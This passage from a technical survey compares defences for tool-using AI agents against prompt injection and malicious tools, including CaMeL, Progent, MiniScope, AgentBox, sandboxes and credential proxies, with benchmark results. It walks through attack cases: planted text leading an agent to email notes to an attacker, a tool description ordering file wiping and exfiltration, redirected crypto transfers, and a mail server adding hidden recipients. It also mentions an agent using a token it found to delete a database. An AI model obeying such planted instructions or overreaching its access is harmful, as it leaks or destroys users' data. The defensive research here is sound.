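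The labels are needed when the recipient depends on the document. If the user had asked to send the notes to everyone who attended, the reading model would have to find the addresses in the notes, and an attacker could list Eve as an attendee. The program would be the same, but Eve's address would carry the label of the notes, so the policy would deny the call. It would also deny a call to send the notes to a real attendee who wasn't in the user's contacts.

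### Progent: rules for tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks its tool calls against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions, such as an amount below a limit or an address that matches a pattern. The checker applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. After blocking a call, it sends the agent an explanation by default so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

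One list of rules can't suit every request, so a language model writes a list for each task and revises it as the agent learns more. The request about the notes might go as follows:

1. From the request alone, the model allows find_contact for "Ana", find_file for the notes, and send_email to any address, because it doesn't know Ana's address yet.
2. The agent looks up Ana. The model proposes to allow send_email only when the recipient is ana@example.com.
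3. The agent opens the notes and reads the planted line. If the line also deceives the model that writes the rules, that model proposes to allow eve@example.com as well.
4. The agent tries to send the notes to Eve.

A solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions implies another, compares each proposed list with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that the list P allows, a new list P′ takes effect automatically only when

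A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The change in step 2 only removes recipients, so it takes effect at once. The change in step 3 would add one, so it needs approval, either from a person or through a setting the user chose in advance. If approval is refused, no rule allows the call in step 4 and the checker blocks it, but Ana still gets her message.

If the agent had opened the notes before looking up Ana, the rules would still have allowed any address, including Eve's. A deceived model could have proposed Eve as the only permitted recipient, and the solver would have accepted this because it narrowed the permissions. The solver prevents permissions from growing without approval, but it doesn't check whether the remaining permissions are the right ones. A stricter first list could leave out send_email until the agent knows the address, but then somebody would have to approve adding permission to email Ana.

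### MiniScope: permissions from the service's own documentation

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) sets a coarser limit that needs no handwritten rules. Many services already publish which operations each OAuth scope allows. MiniScope arranges these scopes in a hierarchy, using the same subset comparison as Xu. When an agent submits a plan, MiniScope picks the scopes the plan requires and asks the user to approve any new ones. It checks each later call against the approved scopes and adds the user's real credential only if the call passes, so the agent never holds that credential.

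Picking the scopes takes some calculation, because several scopes may allow the same operation. This is true of 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar. MiniScope minimises

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. At least one selected scope must allow each call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. Suppose a plan needs two operations. One scope covers the first and allows 3 operations in total, another covers the second and allows 5, and a broad scope covers both and allows 12. MiniScope selects the two narrow scopes, because their total cost is 8.

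This measure counts deleting a mailbox and reading a calendar as one operation each, although developers can substitute a different measure. Xu found that many tasks have no single least powerful option, and points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique.

In the example, MiniScope would prompt the user to approve a scope for sending mail. The agent could then send the notes to Eve without asking again, because the scope covers every recipient. Zhu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee. MiniScope is more useful when the planted instructions require a different kind of action. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction to delete it after replying. Deletion needs a broader scope, so the user sees an unexpected request for full access to the mailbox and can refuse.

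### Attack success and completed tasks

Researchers usually test such defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks involve simulated banking, travel, Slack and office software. In each security test, a tool's reply contains an instruction from an attacker. *Render Before Reading* (2026) explains that the benchmark separately checks the user's task and the attacker's goal. Both results matter because an agent that does nothing will resist every attack.

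*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) tests the published code for CaMeL and Progent, along with its own system, on all of these cases. The tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.5% | 47.2% | 70.1% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 31.0% | 29.9% |
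| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 56.6% | 60.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 68 for the undefended agent. The choice of model may have hurt CaMeL in particular, because its planning model has to write a whole program before it receives any data. Ma and Schmid also had to adapt both rival systems to their test setup.

The policies themselves account for some of CaMeL's losses. Garby and colleagues found that switching on its policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed. They built their own agent in a programming language and used computer-checked proofs to show that the language's labels follow every value. With its checks on, this agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks off. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

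Shi and colleagues report better results for Progent than Ma and Schmid did. When GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the rules, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues allowed harmless read-only tools throughout. They left out two attacks that only tried to steer the agent towards a different hotel, and corrected the results of another by hand because the benchmark counted blocked calls as successes. These changes are reasonable, but they make the results harder to compare with Ma and Schmid's.

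In this test, Progent automatically approved every proposed expansion of the rules to simulate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore had no effect, and the 1.0% mostly measures how well GPT-4o wrote rules. When Progent kept the first list of rules throughout, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Refusing every expansion gave a slightly lower rate than approving them all, and a careful human reviewer reduced the rate to zero.

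On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those the task needed. Handwritten rules stopped all of them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) likewise reports no successful attacks on AgentDojo when Progent used handwritten rules. The agent in that test completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks while under attack.

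Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope's choice of scopes with the choices of five language models, using requests that a language model invented for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They did not measure attack success. The three commercial models matched MiniScope 70–83% of the time, and the two open ones 20–34%. Newer models may do better, as Xu's results suggest. Zhu and colleagues also used MiniScope to examine the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but it requested scopes that covered 50 operations, including deletion, when scopes covering 32 would have been enough.

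For requests that involved several applications, MiniScope raised the average time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, not counting the time users took to answer prompts. Asking GPT-5 to choose the scopes increased the average to 20.50 seconds and added about $0.063 per request. Shi and colleagues give no figures for Progent's delay or cost, but Progent makes at least one extra model call after each tool call to decide whether the rules need updating. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure wrongly refused calls, delay and the burden on users as well as attacks, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria for doing so.

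### Who writes the policy

Each design still relies on somebody's judgement. Someone has to write CaMeL's policy for each tool. MiniScope takes its scopes from the services, but a scope for sending mail doesn't let a user limit the recipients. Handwritten rules for Progent worked best in the tests, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people easily make mistakes when writing them.

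According to the same critique, letting a model update the rules is risky because a hostile tool reply could lead it to relax them. To guard against this, Progent has the model first decide whether an update is needed without seeing the tool's reply, then sends any expansion to the approver. When Shi and colleagues planted text telling the model to allow more tools, attack success rose only slightly, even with every expansion approved. This is encouraging, but they tried only three kinds of attack, and a model that resists those may fail against others.

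*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for coding agents. A model predicts what authority the task will need before it sees any text from the project or any tool output, so text planted there can't influence the prediction. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a limit, and an agent that delegates work can pass on only authority within that limit. But if the project needs something the model did not predict, the agent can't do it without a new decision from outside the task.

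Progent also lets an administrator write general rules that the model's list cannot override. For example, a company could forbid its agents to send payroll files outside the company and let a model write the rules specific to each task.

### When legitimate work depends on untrusted text

Many ordinary requests require an agent to act on what it reads. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to do the tasks on a to-do list in an email from Alice. CaMeL's planning model can't read the email, so it can't plan the tasks. Progent can add the necessary tools after the agent opens the email, but an attacker's instructions could arrive the same way.

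*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes another access-control system that completed fewer AgentDojo tasks under attack, mainly because many of those tasks depend on untrusted sources. It proposes distinguishing more finely between sources, so that an email from a known colleague might be trusted more than a public web page. That would help with Alice's list, unless an attacker had taken over her account. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which includes helpful instructions from third parties and tasks whose plans change partway through, so a defence that ignores every instruction in a document should do worse on it.

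Planning ahead is also difficult when an agent controls a computer through its screen, because the planning model has to allow for many things that might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that CaMeL's plans for such tasks contained an average of 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo.

Each branch also lets untrusted data influence what the agent does. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the notes to Ana, and also to Ben if the notes mention the budget. Any participant can make the agent email Ben by adding the word "budget" to the notes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls this branch steering. An attacker can choose among the actions in the plan but can't add a new one.

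CaMeL's labels also have gaps, so they don't guarantee secrecy on their own. Garby and colleagues adapt a classic example, in which a program should not reveal whether an account balance is above some threshold. The program first sets two variables, tmp and rich, to true. If the balance is high, it sets tmp to false. If tmp is still true, it sets rich to false. At the end, rich is true only if the balance is high. But in that case the program has skipped the line that changes rich, and CaMeL updates a variable's label only when such a line runs. CaMeL therefore still treats rich as public and lets the program send an email that depends on it. An attacker would have trouble getting CaMeL to write such a program, because the planning model doesn't read the attacker's text.

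Other researchers have tried to get the same protection with fewer restrictions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which tracks what data the agent's code may use but uses one agent instead of separate planning and reading models. TACIT completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and blocked every attack except one, in which planted text in a hotel's reviews recommended a different hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack.

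### How users respond to approval prompts

Progent and MiniScope can both leave some decisions to the user. Zhu and colleagues compare when existing products request the user's approval. Claude requested it for every call to a custom MCP server, Codex only for high-risk actions, and the ChatGPT and Claude connectors only once, when the user set them up. Frequent requests give the user more chances to notice something wrong, but they also encourage automatic approval.

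MiniScope lets the user allow a scope once, for the current session or permanently, or refuse it. The researchers simulated three months of Gmail requests with four kinds of user. One always chose "allow once", one always chose "always allow", one gave permanent approval only for reading, and the fourth was a language model given security advice. Users had to answer a prompt for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user. The language model saw a quarter as many prompts as it would have if MiniScope had asked about each operation separately. The user who always chose "always allow" soon saw no more prompts, but by then had given the agent every scope it had asked for.

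In Progent's tests, only 6% of proposed rule changes needed approval. The share of tasks in which users would see a prompt could be higher, because one task can involve several changes. Neither study tested how real people answered approval prompts.

The wording of the question matters as well as the number of questions. A user who asked only for a message to Ana would have good reason to refuse "allow mail to eve@example.com" but would probably accept "allow this agent to send mail", because the task requires it. The more specific question is easier to answer correctly, but the agent has to ask it for each new recipient, which is partly why Zhu and colleagues chose broader permissions.

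### What happens after the call passes

CaMeL, Progent and MiniScope would all have allowed the calls to send the emails that postmark-mcp secretly copied, because the server added the extra recipient after the check. In the example, Ana's address came from the contacts list, she was allowed to read the notes, the rule named her as the recipient, and the user had approved a scope for sending mail. Zhu and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only tools that behave as specified, so a tool for reading email must not delete it.

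Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw brings the check closer to the action:

1. A trusted gateway assembles the complete request, including the recipient, the user, the session and the version of the file.
2. It computes a code from the request with a secret key, using HMAC, as macaroons do. A policy engine approves the request with that exact code.
3. A separate program, the executor, recomputes the code and checks that the approval is recent and unused. Only the executor can call the mail service.

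If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the code no longer matches and the executor rejects the request. In one test, it blocked all 25 attempts to tamper with requests or approvals and accepted all 4 legitimate requests. The policy check took about 15 milliseconds. In the four AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded, the policy allowed an action that was wrong for the task, such as one involving a person the attacker had chosen.

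Ma and Schmid call the first part of this process a preview, but it shows only the request, not its effects. Their proof assumes that identical requests have identical effects, but after the postmark-mcp update, the same request had different effects.

Some programs can preview their effects with a dry run, which lists the planned changes without making them. This can reveal a side effect that the caller overlooked, such as that deleting a volume also deletes its backups. But the tool's own code usually produces the list, so a dishonest author can leave out a hidden action, just as they can leave it out of the tool's description.

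A preview is more reliable if it comes from someone other than the tool's author. For example, a mail server could have a token that lets it create drafts but not send them. The user would open the draft in the mail company's own program and could delete any extra recipient before sending. The narrow token is essential because a server that could also send mail might prepare an accurate draft, then send a second message the user never sees. The user would still have to check every draft, including the blind-copy field.

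Reversible actions give people time to correct a mistake that no check caught. Railway, for example, delays deletion by 48 hours. A mail service could hold each message for a few minutes, but someone would have to notice the extra recipient in that time. Once the message is delivered, the sender can't reliably recall it.

The remaining option is to compare the result with the request. After each call, a separate program with its own credential could read the mail company's log and compare the recipients with those in the call. If the agent addressed the message only to Ana and the log also lists a stranger, the program could disconnect the server. This check would have caught the postmark-mcp copy at the first message, though only after the stranger had received it. Like a search of the Sent folder, it would miss a copy sent over another connection.

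## Isolating tools and limiting where they can connect

A policy check ends when the tool starts running. If the tool runs on the user's own machine, an administrator can also restrict it while it runs, so that the operating system blocks it from files and connections it shouldn't have. This works even when nobody has read the tool's code.

Without isolation or connection limits, a local MCP server runs as an ordinary program under the user's account. It can read any file the user can read and contact any address on the internet.

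### Limits on a tool that runs locally

An administrator can combine four limits:

- A separate process or container. A container gives a program its own view of the machine, with its own files, processes and network connections.
- A restricted file system. The administrator makes only the necessary folders visible inside the container, and makes them read-only where possible.
- No inherited secrets. A program normally receives a copy of the environment variables of whatever started it, and developers often keep passwords and tokens there. The administrator passes on only the ones the tool needs.
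- An egress allowlist, so that the tool can contact only the services it needs for its job.

A mail tool might need access to one token and one network destination, but no folders. Anthropic's documentation warns against restricting only files or only the network. A program with open network access can send out any secret file it can read, while a program that can change system files may be able to regain network access.

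Containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape its container. Anthropic's deployment guide describes two stronger options. gVisor itself handles most of a program's requests to the operating system, so few reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and one lightweight type, Firecracker, can start in under 125 milliseconds.

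### How AgentBound restricts an MCP server

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, apply these limits to MCP servers with a permission manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access a server needs. They based the list of possible permissions on Android's. They dropped those that make sense only on a phone and added some for desktop computers, such as reading environment variables. A program called AgentBox enforces the manifest:

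1. The manifest states general needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections.
2. When the server first runs, the user approves specific permissions, such as read-only access to one folder or connections to one address.
3. AgentBox starts a container, installs the server in it and sets a firewall that blocks all other destinations.
4. If the agent later asks for a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBox stops the run.

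In the researchers' example, an agent writes documentation for a program. One server is allowed to read the code folder and write to a single README file, and another is allowed to fetch pages from a documentation website. An attacker then changes a tool's description to instruct the agent to blank every file it reads and send the contents to an outside address. AgentBox blocks the writes because the code folder is read-only, and blocks the connection because the address is not on the list of allowed addresses.

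The server's code doesn't have to change. Bühler and colleagues hope that developers will eventually distribute a manifest with each server. A dishonest developer could request too much access, so the user still has to choose the folders and addresses carefully. AgentBox also installs the package before it sets the firewall, so an install script can run with open network access. An administrator could reduce this risk by installing the package before adding any secrets to the container.

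### How accurately language models write manifests

Thousands of existing servers have no manifest, so the researchers had language models write manifests from each server's code and documentation. GPT-5 mini produced five drafts per server, and GPT-5 merged them. The researchers ran this process twice for each of 296 popular servers to compare two lists of permissions, at a total cost of $99.25.

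The manifests listed outgoing connections for 83.1% of the servers and environment variables for 79.6%. At least 62.7% of the servers therefore needed both, so they could read a secret and send it out. A manifest that listed only these general categories would protect little, so the specific limits in the second step matter most.

Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9% of the manifests were correct, based on replies from the servers' developers. They sent out 96 manifests for review, and about 71 got no answer. Seventeen developers accepted theirs, four rejected them and four were still discussing them. The 80.9% is the 17 acceptances out of the 21 final decisions. Even if those 21 were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 58% to 95%.

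Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4%, but this counts as agreement every permission that both versions left out, such as access to a camera. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched exactly. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the model had omitted a permission that the researcher included. AgentBox blocks anything unlisted, so an omission would make a tool fail without exposing the user's data. In the other six, the model had added an unnecessary permission, which weakens the protection.

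### Attacks stopped and time added

The researchers first wrote a server that steals an SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other machines. Without restrictions, the server sent the key out. When they blocked the network, it could read the key but not send it. When they also restricted the file system, it couldn't read the key.

In a later test, AgentBox stopped the attacks involving eight of 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, and some of those involving a ninth. In one case, a Google Maps server assembled a different web address while running, which would be hard to notice in the source code. The firewall allowed only Google's address, so the connection failed.

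AgentBox didn't stop the attacks on the other five. Two attacks relied on planted text that affected only the language model, and two exploited flaws in work the server was allowed to do, such as querying its own database. The fifth used a time-telling server whose description contained an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. A separate wallet tool would then send the money to the wrong recipient through a service it was allowed to use.

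These tests favour AgentBox somewhat, because the researchers wrote or checked the manifests by hand and a tester approved the specific permissions, whereas a hurried user might approve more.

On the two test machines, AgentBox added between 89 and 433 milliseconds to a server's startup time, not counting download and installation. Once the server was running, common operations such as reading a file took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine. A single reply from a language model takes far longer than these delays, so speed is not a good reason to leave a server unrestricted.

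### The sandbox in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, includes a sandbox for the shell commands it runs. According to Anthropic, the sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder and a few other places. They can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the name of each destination against a list of allowed domains that starts empty.

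Users have to turn the sandbox on, and it covers only shell commands and the programs those commands start. Local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access, so it would not have restricted postmark-mcp. To isolate MCP servers as well, a user can run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. Anthropic notes that the runtime can also wrap a single MCP server.

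By default, sandboxed commands can also read almost the entire computer, including files that hold credentials. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, an older version of the documentation, adds that commands inherit environment variables and any credentials in them. Users can withhold particular files and variables, but they have to list each one. With the default settings, an agent like the one at PocketOS could still find a token in an unrelated file.

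If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. The agent may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, often after asking the user. Administrators can turn off both behaviours.

A sandbox works even when users are not paying attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Adding the sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, because the agent could run most commands within fixed limits.

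A sandbox can have its own bugs, so it is worth testing one by trying something it should block. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug, since fixed, in which the runtime didn't properly enforce network limits if a user allowed no domains.

Isolation can also interfere with legitimate work. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, originally ran local MCP servers inside a virtual machine. Anthropic moved them out because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine was updated, and in some cases needed databases or other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to enable. Customers' security teams also complained that their monitoring software couldn't detect activity inside the virtual machine.

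### Proxies that hold credentials

A mail tool with no secrets can't log in to the mail service. One solution is a proxy that holds the token and adds it after the request has left the sandbox. ZenML, a company that makes software for running machine-learning workflows, traces one such request in its documentation:

1. The agent requests a page from an internal wiki, without a token.
2. The container's network settings send the request to the proxy.
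3. The proxy looks up the wiki in its table of hosts and tokens, adds the matching token and forwards the request.
4. The wiki returns the page, which the agent receives without ever seeing the token.

Claude Code offers a variation in which commands receive a placeholder instead of the real credential. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real credential when it forwards a request to an approved host.

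These proxies protect the secret from theft by keeping it out of the sandbox, but they don't by themselves limit what the agent can do with it. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in such a proxy, the agent couldn't have found it in a file. But if the proxy added the token to every request to Railway's API, the agent could still have deleted the database.

The proxy becomes a confused deputy if it adds credentials to any request it receives. A tool could then make the proxy send the mail token to a stranger's server, even though the tool has no permission to read the token itself. LiteLLM fixed a similar fault in its router. Claude Code's proxy adds credentials only to requests for allowed domains, but Anthropic says it can send a credential to all of those domains if the user doesn't specify which hosts should receive it.

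Several conditions prevent this:

- The proxy ties each credential to the exact hosts that need it, and confirms a host's identity before sending the credential.
- It accepts requests only from the sandbox it serves. Otherwise, other programs could use its credentials.
- It checks the requested operation as well as the destination. In the PocketOS case, it would have allowed changes to domains and refused to delete a volume.
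- Nothing inside the sandbox can change these rules. Claude Code ignores placeholder rules in a project's own files, because a downloaded project could otherwise tell the proxy where to send the user's credentials.

To check operations, the proxy has to decrypt requests and understand each service's format, which takes more work than matching host names. A proxy that holds many credentials is also an attractive target. SANS, a security training organisation, describes LiteLLM as "one of the highest-density credential targets in any infrastructure". If each task had its own proxy with only that task's credentials, breaking into one would expose fewer credentials.

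### What an allowed destination can do

An egress allowlist lists the services a program may contact, but a service can do many things for its callers. Anthropic's account of how it contains Claude describes learning this from a flaw in Claude Cowork. Willison (2026) linked to that account as newly published on 30 May.

Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's API, because the product can't work without it. Someone outside the company reported that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list.

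Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations. It wrote, "Every function reachable through any domain on an allowlist is now an attack surface."

The point can be put in the terms used earlier for permission and authority. Let D be the set of allowed destinations and C the set of credentials a program can present. If F(d, c) is the set of things that service d will do for someone with credential c, the program's authority over these services is

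A = ⋃ F(d, c), for every d in D and c in C

In the Cowork case, D contained the right service, but C included a stranger's key. Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes a request to Anthropic's API only if it carries the session token issued to that machine. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer.

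This fix reduced C, but the agent can still do anything the remaining token allows. The risk is greater with services where anyone can open an account, and the Claude Code documentation warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak. Read-only web access has a similar weakness, because a site can take an action when a program opens a page.

Checks on individual tool calls have the same problem. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), whose tests included unmodified MCP servers on an isolated network, found that you can't tell from a call's permission whether it sends sensitive text to an approved destination.

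### Would a container have stopped postmark-mcp?

Suppose a developer had run version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp with all four limits. The server would have had no access to the developer's folders, one secret (the mail token) and one allowed destination (Postmark's API). The user asks the agent to email the meeting notes to Ana:

1. The agent calls the tool with Ana's address and the text of the notes.
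2. The server adds the hidden recipient and builds one request to Postmark.
3. The firewall sees a connection to Postmark and allows it.
4. Postmark finds a valid token and delivers the message to Ana and the stranger.

The server broke none of the limits, because the copy was part of a permitted request to a permitted service. The redirected cryptocurrency transfers got past AgentBox for the same reason.

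*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, recommends tokens that list each tool's rights, so that a compromised tool cannot gain more. In this case, only a limit on recipients would have helped.

| Control | Effect on the hidden copy |
|---|---|
| Container with no access to the user's folders | None, because the agent supplied the text |
| Only one secret, the mail token | None, because the server needed that token |
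| Egress allowlist | None, because the copy went through Postmark |
| Proxy that adds the token for Postmark only | None, because the destination was correct |
| Proxy that compares recipients with the agent's call | Blocks the message |
| Mail account limited to approved recipients | Blocks the message, unless the stranger is approved |
| Comparison with Postmark's log | Detects the copy after delivery |

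The control that fits this case best is a proxy that compares recipients. The agent's client sends the proxy the list of recipients from the call, T. The proxy then decrypts the server's request to Postmark and collects every address in it, including blind copies, as the set Q. It forwards the request only if

Q ⊆ T

Here T contains only Ana, while Q also contains the stranger, so the proxy blocks the message before anyone receives it. T has to come from the client, because a malicious server could supply a false list.

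Someone would have to build this, because Claude Code's proxy doesn't inspect encrypted requests by default, although Anthropic lets users substitute a proxy with their own rules. The substitute would need to parse Postmark's request format and match each request to the right call when the agent sends several messages at once. It would also need exceptions for wanted additions, such as an archive copy required by company policy. A fixed list of approved recipients is simpler and works well for internal mail, but less well for a company that writes to new customers every day.

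The container would still have been worth using. If a later version of postmark-mcp had tried to read the developer's SSH keys or contact another server, the limits would have stopped it. Installing Cline 2.3.0 in a container would also have confined the unwanted OpenClaw agent to it.

### Remote tools

The user can't isolate a tool in a container when it runs on somebody else's machines, and the agent's allowlist doesn't cover the connections the tool makes.

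The user also can't see when a remote tool changes. Anthropic points out that someone can read a local tool's code and pin its version, while a remote tool's behaviour can change at any time after the user approves it. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory, and it advises treating any others as untrusted and trying them first with fake data. Such a trial can reveal existing problems, but not ones the provider introduces later.

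Most local tools also have a remote part. A containerised mail server still passes the message to a mail company, and the container doesn't affect what that company does with it. Users therefore need protections that don't depend on controlling the machine.

A first step is to send tools less data. If an agent needs one paragraph of a document translated, it can send only that paragraph. The translation service then can't leak the rest, though the translation may be worse without the surrounding text.

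A restricted service account limits what a tool can reach in the service it connects to. For example, a company could give a mail tool its own mailbox with no old messages. A fault in the tool could then delete only the mail in that mailbox, even if its token was broader than necessary. The tool could still send messages in the company's name, so the account doesn't replace a narrow token.

The receiving service can also enforce limits, such as a maximum number of messages per hour or a daily spending cap at a bank. These apply to every request that uses the account, whether it came from the agent, the tool or a thief. The service has to offer them, though, and they often limit the damage without preventing the first unwanted action.

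A contract can require a provider to delete data after use, name its subcontractors and announce changes in advance. It can't stop the provider from copying a message, but it gives the customer a legal claim if that happens. Contracts offer little protection against an independent developer who has promised nothing and may be hard to find, as with postmark-mcp.

A proxy on the user's side can log what the agent sent to a remote tool and what came back, but not what the tool did in between. To find that out, the user needs records from the service where the action took place, such as the mail company's delivery log. Anthropic notes that when planted text leads an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. It therefore recommends inspecting a tool's replies before the language model reads them, even though this adds a delay and will miss some attacks.
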